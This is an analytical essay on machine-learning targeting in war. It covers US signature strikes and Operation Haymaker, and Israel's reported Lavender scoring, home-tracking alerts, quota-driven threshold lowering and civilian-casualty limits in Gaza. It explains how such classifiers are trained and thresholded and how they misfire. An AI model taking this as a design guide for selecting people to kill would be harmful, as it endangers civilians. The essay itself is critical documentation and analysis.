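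There is better evidence that the United States has attacked people without knowing who they were. In a "signature strike", the attacker selects people by their behaviour. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in The Jordan Times, claims that most US drone strikes are of this kind. According to the complaint in Zaidan's case, President Obama's 2013 rules for strikes outside active war zones included guidance on designating people whose identities were unknown. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

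Officials who know a target's name may still track the wrong phone. The intelligence source who leaked the military documents behind The Intercept's Drone Papers series said that analysts sometimes learned months later that a target's phone was really his mother's. A 2013 Pentagon study found that signals intelligence made up more than half of the intelligence used to track potential targets in Yemen and Somalia, although it called those capabilities "poor" and "limited".

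### Counting the unidentified dead

The Drone Papers also cover Operation Haymaker, a US campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013. Its missions targeted particular individuals, so they were not signature strikes, and no public evidence connects them to SKYNET. The campaign is relevant here because of how the military counted its results.

Over five months in 2012, US forces carried out 27 raids and 27 airstrikes, according to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*. The raids captured 61 people, 13 of them intended targets, and killed two. The airstrikes hit 19 intended targets, and the military recorded 155 people as "enemy killed in action". The 155 may include the 19, so the strikes killed 136 to 155 other people, or seven to eight for each intended target.

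The military's table also gives what appears to be a success rate, the number of intended targets divided by the number of missions, which is 48% for raids and 70% for airstrikes. Airstrikes look better by this measure because it leaves out the other deaths, as would a planner who scores only success. Commanders had another reason to prefer drones, since several helicopters had crashed in the mountains during earlier operations (Morgan, *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet’s mettle*).

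The Intercept's source said that the military labelled the dead as enemies unless evidence showed that they were not men of military age or not combatants. This account comes from one anonymous person, and US Special Operations Command in Afghanistan declined to comment. The law instead presumes that people are civilians, as discussed later.

Under such a rule, a penalty for civilian deaths does not apply to an unidentified man whom the military records as an enemy. If superiors also credit a unit for enemies killed, killing him raises its total, and an objective meant to reward military progress rewards killing bystanders. The published documents do not establish that Haymaker's commanders received credit in this way. The records would also make poor training data, because a model trained on them would learn to classify men who had merely stood near a target as enemies.

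In its own assessment of the campaign, the military looked beyond the number of dead and reached an unfavourable conclusion. It judged the loss of key al-Qaeda members in the region "marginal" and wrote that the strikes had killed one al-Qaeda target a year, a rate that let the group "easily" rebuild.

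## Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have said that they used a score similar to SKYNET's to decide whom to bomb in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported the accounts of six officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the war that began in October 2023. They said that a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The Israeli military rejects this account.

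The army needed such a program because its policy had changed. In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army was prepared to kill at home. An officer had to cross-check evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there, which was manageable for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, which meant tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

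### From surveillance records to a score

Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly all of them a rating from 1 to 100. According to Abraham's sources, developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program then searched the rest of the population for features those members shared and gave a high rating to anyone with several of them.

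Nobody has published the list of features Lavender uses. The closest substitute is *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Sariel describes a "target machine" that uses hundreds or thousands of features. People choose the features at first, and the machine later identifies them automatically. His examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. Human Rights Watch, which examined the book in a Q&A on Israeli digital tools, cautions that no one can fully know what raises a Lavender score without access to the program.

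All three of Sariel's examples have ordinary explanations. A militant may share a chat group with his cousins or the other residents of his building. War also makes some of these behaviors more common. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in wartime. Unless the developers adjusted for this, a model trained on peacetime records would have rated many displaced people as more likely to be militants than before.

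The other main technical source is a lecture that "Col. Yoav", head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said the army had first used it in Gaza in May 2021. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology, and the account of the method below assumes that this is correct.

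### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Developers usually train a classifier on examples of both kinds, such as emails users have marked as spam and emails they have marked as legitimate. An intelligence service has a list of people it believes are militants, but no comparable list of people it has established are civilians. Learning from positive and unlabelled examples is a way to train a model without the second list. The SKYNET team did something similar when it assumed that the users of 100,000 random phones were innocent.

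Suppose a service has listed 1,000 militants and holds records on a million other adults, of whom 20,000 are militants it has not discovered. The software computes the same features for everyone. Perhaps 30% of the listed militants share a chat group with another known militant, compared with 3% of everyone else. The feature is ten times as common on the list, so the model gives a higher score to anyone who has it. Training repeats this comparison across all the features and finds the combination that best separates the list from the rest. The developers then apply the model to the million unlisted people and treat those who most resemble the list as suspects.

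In this example, 30,000 unlisted people share a chat group with a known militant. If undiscovered militants share one at the same 30% rate as listed militants, 6,000 of the 30,000 are militants and 24,000 are civilians. More features would narrow the group, but perhaps by less than expected from their number, because a single relationship can produce several of them. A militant's brother, for example, may be in his chat group, call him every day and have lived at his address.

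The method also makes an assumption about how people came to be on the list. Let x stand for a person's features. What the model can estimate from its training data is the probability that someone with those features is on the list:

P(listed | x) = P(militant | x) × c(x)

Here c(x) is the probability that the service has already listed a militant with features x. If c is the same for all militants, ranking people by their resemblance to the list gives the same order as ranking them by how likely they are to be militants. If c varies, the ranking also reflects how easily the service notices different kinds of people. B.'s remark about junior operatives suggests that c varied a lot, because the known militants were probably more senior than the men the army now wanted to find. A model trained on the known militants could miss a junior fighter who seldom used a phone and give a high score to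 a civilian whose calls resembled a commander's.

For the same reason, a rating of 80 does not necessarily mean that 80% of people with that rating are militants. In an interview with netzpolitik.org (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*), computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the rating as a statistical "likeness" converted to a scale. Human Rights Watch goes further, saying the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too strong a criticism of the method in general, since analysts can check its results on a sample. The harder problem in Gaza was establishing who in the sample was really a militant.

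### Widening the label

The formula above also counts everyone on the list as a militant. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said some were not. He said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers, who carry out rescues, and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants.

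The effect extends to people who are not on the list. Suppose 5% of 1,000 listed fighters take calls at all hours from a dispatcher, compared with 2% of the general population. This pattern is weak evidence that someone is a fighter, because it is only 2.5 times as common on the list as in the general population. Now suppose the developers add 250 civil defence workers, 80% of whom have the pattern. Of the 1,250 people now on the list, 250 have the pattern, or 20%, which is ten times the rate in the general population. The model will now raise the scores of ambulance drivers and electricity repair crews, although nobody labelled them as operatives.

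The source made the same point about Lavender, arguing that even someone who thought the civil defence workers deserved to die should worry that training the system on their communications would lead it to select other civilians by mistake. Another source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. A developer has to answer such questions yes or no for each training example, and the model then applies the answers to the whole population.

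### What the 90 percent figure measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence, according to Abraham's sources. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, about one in 62 of Gaza's residents.

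If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, Lavender misidentified 3,700 of them. If the sample behind that figure contained 300 people, the true accuracy could easily have been from 87% to 93%, which would mean between about 2,600 and 4,800 errors.

It is less clear what counted as an error. Abraham says the analysts checked for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere writes that the remaining 10% were not members of its military wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. If the analysts checked only for affiliation, some of the "correct" 90% may have been civilians. The analysts also had to rely on other intelligence about the same people, which may have contained the same mistakes.

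Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes wrongly flagged people because their communications resembled a militant's. These included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. Flagging the relatives is an example of the mistake described earlier, in which a system treats a person's connection to a target as evidence about that person.

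Relatives were also at risk when Lavender had identified the right man. B. said that targets often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army would then bomb at home with his family. He attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to this. Checking whether the original owner belonged to Hamas would not necessarily reveal such an error, and a phone could change hands after the check.

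The last human review was unlikely to find it either. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the voice. The armed groups' military wings have no women, so a female voice suggested a mistake. This check could catch a phone that had passed to a target's wife, but it would miss one that had passed to his brother, or a male police officer with a high score. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", although a strike still required an assessment of expected civilian deaths.

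Attackers have a legal duty to verify targets even when time is short. In its 2026 paper on military AI, Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who deliberately shortens the time for checks cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

### Lowering the threshold to find more targets

The number of people Lavender marked depended on where officers set the threshold, and B. said they moved it to meet demand. On days without enough targets above the usual rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets, and that the unit finished the ones it had very quickly.

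Similar pressure also seems to have come from the top of government. About 48 hours into the war, Israel's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026) takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in a strongly critical commentary, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the entire 2014 war. That total includes buildings and other sites as well as people, so it does not measure Lavender's contribution.

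The figures below are invented to illustrate the possible effects of a daily quota. In this example, headquarters wants 100 new human targets every day, and the unit works down a ranked list.

| Day | Lowest rating marked | Fighters among the 100 | Civilians among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 84 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 79 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 75 | 45 | 55 |
| 5 | 72 | 30 | 70 |

An analyst who samples the first day's list will find it 90% accurate. By the fifth day, most of the new targets are civilians, as are 200 of the 500 people marked so far. A man rated 80 is safe on the first two days but becomes a target on the third because the unit has run out of people with higher ratings. It has learned nothing new about him.

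With a fixed threshold of 90, the unit would have had no new targets after the first day until fresh intelligence arrived. Lowering the threshold finds 210 more fighters but also marks 190 more civilians. A commander might accept or refuse that trade-off if asked, but the quota doesn't require anyone to ask. The real figures for Lavender are unknown, and its accuracy may have fallen more slowly or faster than in this example.

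B. said that both the definition of an operative and the threshold changed. When the army used a broader definition, he said, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence personnel, who helped the Hamas government but did not "really endanger soldiers". He thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

The officers say Lavender's objective was to rank people by their resemblance to known operatives. Like SKYNET's, it neither rewarded nor penalized harm, but the demand for more targets could reward it. As with the count of enemies killed in Operation Haymaker, a superior who judged a unit by targets struck would also credit it for striking any relatives and police officers whom Lavender had wrongly flagged. If he counted only targets generated, he would credit the unit for marking those people. The officers describe constant pressure for numbers, but no published document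 sets a quota or shows that the army formally judged units in this way.

### Why some officers trusted the statistics

Not all of Abraham's sources regretted relying on Lavender. B. said the system had "proven itself" and that "the machine did it coldly", which "made it easier". He said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days before. Everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October.

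This argument is partly right, because a grieving officer might judge two identical files differently, or read every ambiguous call as proof of guilt, while a model with a fixed threshold gives the same answer each time. But by B.'s own account, officers under pressure moved the threshold. Other people had already chosen whom to label as an operative. Anger could affect both decisions, and the effect would then extend to thousands of cases at once. It may also be fairer to compare Lavender with the army's earlier procedure, in which an officer had to assemble and cross-check evidence, than with a lone soldier's judgement.

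Another officer defended the lists by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target, so an army accepts the program's margin of error and the risk of killing civilians by mistake. He thought it worth verifying the intelligence by hand for a senior commander, but not for a junior militant. The army really was short of time once it had decided to pursue tens of thousands of men. But it also gains less by killing a junior militant, while a mistaken strike kills a civilian whatever the supposed target's rank. If anything, the smaller gain is a reason to tolerate fewer mistakes. One source who used the lists called such men "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army wanted to bomb a house to kill one.

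### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied to +972 that any kill list existed. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a ...". It described the tool as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

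Parts of this reply are compatible with the officers' accounts, which described a list of suspects, most of them unconfirmed. A database can also contain a column of ratings, so calling Lavender a database does not establish how the entries got there. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet, which leaves the same question open.

The army's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which one of its officers described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants. In its statement, the army did not explain this apparent discrepancy. It may have stopped using the tool, or it may regard the ratings as an aid to analysts rather than as predictions.

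The two accounts of human review differ partly because the IDF cites what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if the army relaxed its checks in practice, but the officers say the relaxation was authorised. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

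### Evidence since the first reports

An NZ Herald article also describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that uses a percentage score to predict membership of a militant group, but it does not confirm the 90% figure or the 20-second reviews.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese magazine article about the film, reports that the interviewees describe a program that analysed the call patterns of known Hamas members and picked out similar numbers from tens of thousands of monitored phones. This fits the earlier account of Lavender but is not fully independent confirmation, because Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier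 investigations.

The military denied the film's content and described the participants as junior officers. The Guardian, which produced the film, called that description false and said its investigation drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*. The military has also opened an inquiry into the testimony from Unit 8200 and whether the film used classified material (Yehoshua, 2026, *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*). The inquiry suggests that the military thinks some of the speakers and documents may be genuine, though genuine sources can still be wrong about how a program works.

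In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, an article for investigative journalists, Abraham says that some of the sources are whistleblowers and others speak openly because they think everything the army has done in the war is justified. Officers in the second group have less reason to exaggerate the army's faults, and B.'s defence of the system makes his account of the falling threshold more credible.

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that a classified Israeli database recorded about 8,900 militants killed, and calculates that at least 83% of the Palestinian dead were civilians. The calculation covers all Israeli attacks, not only those that used Lavender, and counts any militant missing from the database as a civilian. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure Lavender's error rate, because a list with no errors would produce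 the same proportion if each strike killed one militant and five civilians in his household.

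## Strikes on family homes and limits on expected civilian deaths

A Lavender rating could mark a man as a target but did not give his location. Israeli officers used other programs to track marked people's phones and alert an officer when one of these people arrived at a particular place, often the family home. The best known is called "Where's Daddy?"

Human Rights Watch confirmed in *Questions and Answers* (2024) that the Israeli military was using a tool that does this, but could not confirm any other technical details. The military had not answered the detailed questions Human Rights Watch sent it in May 2024, according to the accompanying press release, *Gaza* (2024).

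Most public information about the tool's use comes from the officers Abraham interviewed about Lavender. They said the army's surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a private house. The tracking programs followed thousands of people at once, and when an alert came, the officer marked the house for bombing. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand names, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later, one source said, the list included everyone Lavender had marked, some of them minors. Another source said he once added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. Officers had also lowered Lavender's threshold when there were too few strikes, and in both cases they put people at risk without any new evidence about them.

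A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), partly supports this account. It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, some of whom described a system that compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to establish whether they had found a wanted militant. In this version, soldiers made a further check after an alert and before any bombing, although the amount of checking varied by unit.

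Human Rights Watch argues that phone location is not accurate enough to establish that a specific person is in a specific place. Cell towers give only an approximate position, and if a militant had passed his phone to his brother, the alert would have come when the brother got home.

### Why the army struck people at home

The officers' main explanation for bombing homes was convenience. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," said A., an intelligence officer, who told Abraham that the army bombed people there "as a first option". The army already has the address a fighter returns to, so it doesn't have to find and follow him while he is on the move. The method suited junior operatives in particular, because most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war starts, according to +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*.

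The military says civilians die because Hamas places its fighters and weapons among them. Abraham's sources partly agreed, describing tunnels under hospitals and schools and militants travelling in ambulances. But they said no military activity took place in the homes where the army bombed suspected militants. One of +972 Magazine's earlier sources compared the practice to Palestinian militants bombing Israeli soldiers' family homes while the soldiers were home for the weekend.

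The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. This denial does not rule out attacks on individual militants at home, and the IDF also says that any member of an armed group's military wing is a lawful target. Kingsley reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 allowed officers to attack the lowest-ranking fighters even when they were at home with relatives and neighbours. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack, but said it had continued to follow the law.

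### Whether the objective rewarded the families' deaths

After 7 October, a senior intelligence officer told his staff that the goal was to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible", according to one of +972 Magazine's sources. As in the earlier example of a strike on a man at home, using the family's routine to find him serves this goal, while killing the family does not. But the goal also provides no reason to spare them if the expected deaths are below the limit.

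Once the limit on expected civilian deaths starts to block strikes, the family's presence affects the number of operatives killed. B., the senior officer who had used Lavender, said the limit for a junior operative fell to five after the first week, which made attacks "really difficult" because his unit could not bomb a house when the whole family was in. A planner judged by operatives killed would then want the family to leave, or to appear to have left. Warning them would probably also warn the target, whereas a low estimate of how many people were at home would bring the strike under the limit without alerting anyone. The method used to estimate how many people were at home often gave numbers that were too low, though the officers do not accuse colleagues of lowering them deliberately.

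Some evidence suggests a worse objective, revenge. D., another intelligence officer, thought the policy was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge", though he stressed that nobody had told his unit that revenge was the goal. In a leaked recording that +972 Magazine reported in 2025, Aharon Haliva, who headed military intelligence at the time of the Hamas attack, said that 50 Palestinians must die for every Israeli killed that day, and that it did not matter if they were children. A commander who held that view would have counted the families' deaths toward the objective.

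The officers' accounts of the home strikes fit indifference to civilian deaths better than a desire for them. A planner who wanted deaths would prefer a full house to an emptier one, but Abraham's sources do not describe anyone choosing targets that way. They describe looking for whoever was easiest to find. But with a limit as high as 20 expected civilian deaths, indifferent planners and planners who wanted deaths would usually have chosen the same strikes, so the accounts cannot rule out that some commanders also wanted the deaths.

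B. believed that the deaths would work against Israel because bereaved families would make it much easier for Hamas to recruit over the next ten years. If he is right, killing families can increase the number of militants, an effect that a count of operatives killed this week does not include.

### How the ceilings worked

The army's target files list the number of civilians likely to die in each strike. A general directive sets which files officers may act on. One source told +972 Magazine that "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on all targets where five or fewer civilians would die. Kingsley describes four levels, with limits of 0, 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. Kingsley also reports that the order of 7 October made 20 the standard limit and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes within that limit.

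| Target and period | Reported limit on expected civilian deaths | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza before October 2023 | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| Any militant, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | Kingsley |
| Junior operatives, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20, at one point 5 | Abraham |
| Low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat, from 5 November 2023 | 10 without special permission | Kingsley |
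| Some senior commanders | Over 100, and about 300 in one case | Abraham |
| US limit for Osama bin Laden | 30 | Abraham, quoting a US general |
| US limit for a low-level Islamic State commander | Typically 0 | Abraham, quoting a US general |

The two investigations broadly agree, but Kingsley does not report the temporary drop to five that B. described, and Abraham's sources disagreed on whether the early limit was 15 or 20. Different units may have received different instructions, or the officers may have misremembered. The New York Times had an advantage here because its reporters reviewed military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content.

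The limit for senior commanders rose with rank. D. described "a calculation" of how many civilians could die for a brigade commander and how many for a battalion commander. According to Abraham's sources, the army authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, although it knew only roughly where he was. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that in at least three major strikes on commanders, the army dropped several 2,000-pound bombs over a wide area, killed scores of civilians and missed the commander.

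The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target, not an assessment by category. Abraham's sources said this was not done for junior operatives. A fixed limit is compatible with individual assessment if it only determines who may approve a strike. An officer allowed to risk 20 deaths could still decide that killing a particular junior fighter did not justify risking 15. Kingsley writes that a group of officers, often including a military lawyer, is usually supposed to review each plan. But A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Other sources said the fixed number saved time, which it would not have done if officers had still weighed every case.

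Limiting the expected civilian deaths in each strike does not limit the total. For two days the army also limited the total, under an order of 8 October that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day across Gaza. Military officials called it a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told The New York Times that officers might read it as a quota to fill. The army's 15,000 targets in the first 35 days average about 430 a day, so a cap of 500 would have allowed little more than one endangered civilian per target on average. Many of those targets were not homes and some endangered nobody, but as few as 25 strikes on homes, with up to 20 expected deaths each, could have reached the cap.

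### Earlier Israeli and American practice

Israel had bombed commanders at home before. In 2002 it dropped a one-ton bomb on the house of Salah Shehade, who led Hamas's military wing. The bomb killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, by +972 Magazine's count. After the outcry, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb in 2003 on a building where Hamas's leaders were meeting, despite fears that it might be too small to kill them. The leaders, including Mohammed Deif, escaped. The army had given up some chance of success to spare the other people in the building, as Michael Walzer's condition requires. It attacked Deif again in July 2024, killing at least 57 people, according to a count by the monitoring group Airwars that Kingsley cites.

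Strikes on homes became more common in the 2014 war, when they killed 606 members of the families who lived there. The smaller operations that followed also harmed families. On 9 May 2023, strikes at 2 a.m. on three Islamic Jihad commanders killed ten civilians, according to Amnesty International. One commander, Khalil al-Bahtini, died with his wife and five-year-old daughter, according to Airwars. The main change that October was that the army would also bomb people of lower rank at home. A security official who had worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine that a strike on a house marked Collateral Damage 5 would be approved only if a senior commander was known to live there.

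In August 2014 the army telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. These warnings let everyone escape, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the army bombed him without warning at his siblings' home and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, his brother told Kingsley. An objective that counts only militants killed would favour the second attack.

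The American figures come from Peter Gersten, a general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. He said that an attack expected to kill 15 civilians was outside normal procedure and required permission from the head of US Central Command. Under a limit of zero for low-level commanders, a strike expected to kill civilians could therefore still go ahead if someone more senior approved it. In Gaza, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike expected to kill more than 15 civilians.

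The Israeli military told The New York Times that the war was "hardly comparable" with others, citing the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. The tunnels are a good reason to expect more civilian deaths in attacks on commanders underground, but they do much less to explain a higher limit on expected civilian deaths when the target is a junior fighter asleep in a house that Hamas was not using.

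### Estimating how many people were in a house

A limit on expected deaths is only as reliable as the estimate that officers compare with it. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying who was in a building. After 7 October they largely relied on an automated estimate, according to +972 Magazine and Kingsley, whose account of the estimate draws on 17 soldiers and officials.

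The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It estimated how many phones were active in each sector and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels. Officers then assumed that the people in any one building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector:

estimated occupants = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents still present

If half of a sector's residents appeared to have left, the program counted a house with ten prewar residents as containing five people. Some of its estimates were not whole numbers.

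The assumption fails when people gather, as they often do in war. Suppose a sector has ten houses with ten residents each, half of the residents flee, and the other 50 crowd into the two sturdiest houses. The program estimates five people in every house. Its total of 50 is right, but eight houses are empty and the other two contain 25 people each. Under a ceiling of 20, both crowded houses should be off limits, but the program clears them.

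Something similar seems to have happened to the Malaka family on the edge of Gaza City. Before the war, 16 of them lived in a three-storey house. By 16 November 2023, dozens of relatives had joined them, while most of the neighbourhood had left. If a fifth of the area's residents had remained, the formula would have given about three occupants. Two surviving brothers, who gave Kingsley a family tree, said there were 52 people in the house and at least 42 died when the army struck what it said was a tunnel. The military did not disclose its estimate for the house, so the formula's part in the decision is an inference.

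Power cuts introduce another error, because a phone with a flat battery looks the same as one whose owner has left. A blackout therefore lowers the estimate of how many people remain and makes a strike easier to approve. The prewar figures may also have been out of date. Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently published online by mistake. The population figures in it for the 620 blocks matched a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for.

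Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* points out that statistics can be more accurate than spies. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. The true figure was 245, and intelligence reports had put it at 1,400. But the mathematicians were estimating a total, so errors about individual tanks didn't matter. An officer deciding whether to bomb a house needs to know about that house, and an average that is accurate for the neighbourhood can be badly wrong for a single house.

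Officers sometimes used better methods to check who was with a target, such as hacking his phone to listen to the people around him or trying to trace the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Just Security argues that Israel could also have watched almost any building in Gaza with drones at short notice. Officers told Kingsley that they often lacked the time or resources for thorough surveillance because they were pursuing so many targets.

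US special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the occupancy model in November 2023, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more. The IDF says it uses various methods to reach the most accurate assessment possible. It told The Washington Post that its data tools had "minimised collateral damage", according to NZ Herald's republished version of the article. The military would have had difficulty testing this claim for the occupancy model, because it rarely tried to count the civilian dead after a strike, according to 11 officers who spoke to Kingsley.

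### Cheap bombs for low-ranking targets

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army killed junior operatives marked by Lavender only with unguided bombs. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," said C., one of the officers. The safety of a junior target's neighbours therefore depended partly on the price of the weapon. If he lived in a high-rise, the army would usually leave him alone, because killing him would take a costly bomb designed to destroy a single floor. If he lived in a building of a few floors, the army could bring the whole building down on everyone inside.

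According to Kingsley, the air force also used unguided bombs because it had dropped so many one-ton bombs by November 2023 that it was running short of guidance kits. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage is a reason to save guided bombs for important targets.

The IDF replies that it chooses weapons on operational and humanitarian grounds, that developed militaries everywhere use unguided bombs, and that its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them. It also says that a clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. A US intelligence estimate reported by CNN in December 2023 put the unguided share at about 45%, which would make that majority fairly narrow. Guidance alone also does little to protect a family when the bomb is large enough to destroy the house. The bomb that killed the al-Najjar family was a guided one-ton bomb, and it hit the building it was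 aimed at. A smaller bomb might have done more to protect people in other apartments than a better-aimed one.

The officers' accounts suggest that planners took more care to save bombs than to spare civilians. E., another intelligence source, said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If E. is right, the need to save bombs limited the campaign when the ceiling on deaths had not. Other sources said the change came later and also attributed it to American pressure and the destruction of most of the homes.

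### The hours between alert and strike

The program's alert showed where a phone was at that moment, but the bomb could fall hours later. B. said the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his unit had marked. Another source described an alert at 8 p.m. and a strike at 3 a.m. By then the target had moved to another house with his family, and the bomb hit a building with two other families with children inside.

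Three of +972 Magazine's sources said they had witnessed a strike on a private home where the target turned out to be absent. Kingsley reports a similar case from mid-November 2023, when the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. It killed two women, and he survived because he had left. Even if a target had only a 5% chance of leaving in any given hour, there would be about a 30% chance that he had left within seven hours.

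When the target is absent, the civilians' deaths gain the army nothing. A commander who counted militants killed would therefore have a reason to order a second check before a strike. But according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior operatives to save time. Officers received a report on whether the building had blown up, and often did not know whether the target was dead. Such a report did not distinguish a strike that killed two families and missed its target from a successful one, so nobody had much reason to shorten the delay between locating a target and striking.

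### Evidence from the deaths

By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the whole of the 2014 war, according to United Nations figures reported by +972 Magazine. These figures are consistent with the officers' accounts, but they do not show how many of the families lived with a suspected militant. The 2023 war was also much larger, and displaced relatives were sheltering together, so a strike on any building could kill more members of one family.

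Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere since its founding a decade earlier. The count includes strikes on all kinds of targets, but it suggests that a limit of 20 was not a formality that officers rarely came close to reaching.

There is little direct evidence on how often the intended target was present. In one case Amnesty International investigated, a strike on an apartment building in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people on 10 October 2023. A Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time.

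In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian estimated that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. They based the estimate on an Israeli database of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the two armed groups. In May 2025, the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. The civilian share rises to 86% if only those listed as certainly dead are counted as fighters.

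The database omits fighters whom the army could not name or who belonged to neither group, so the true civilian share could be lower. But the ministry's total probably leaves out many people still under rubble. In January 2025 Israel's chief of staff said that the army had killed 20,000 militants, and even that higher number would leave about 62% of the May total as civilians. The military at first did not dispute the figures, according to +972 Magazine, then three weeks later called them incorrect without explaining why.

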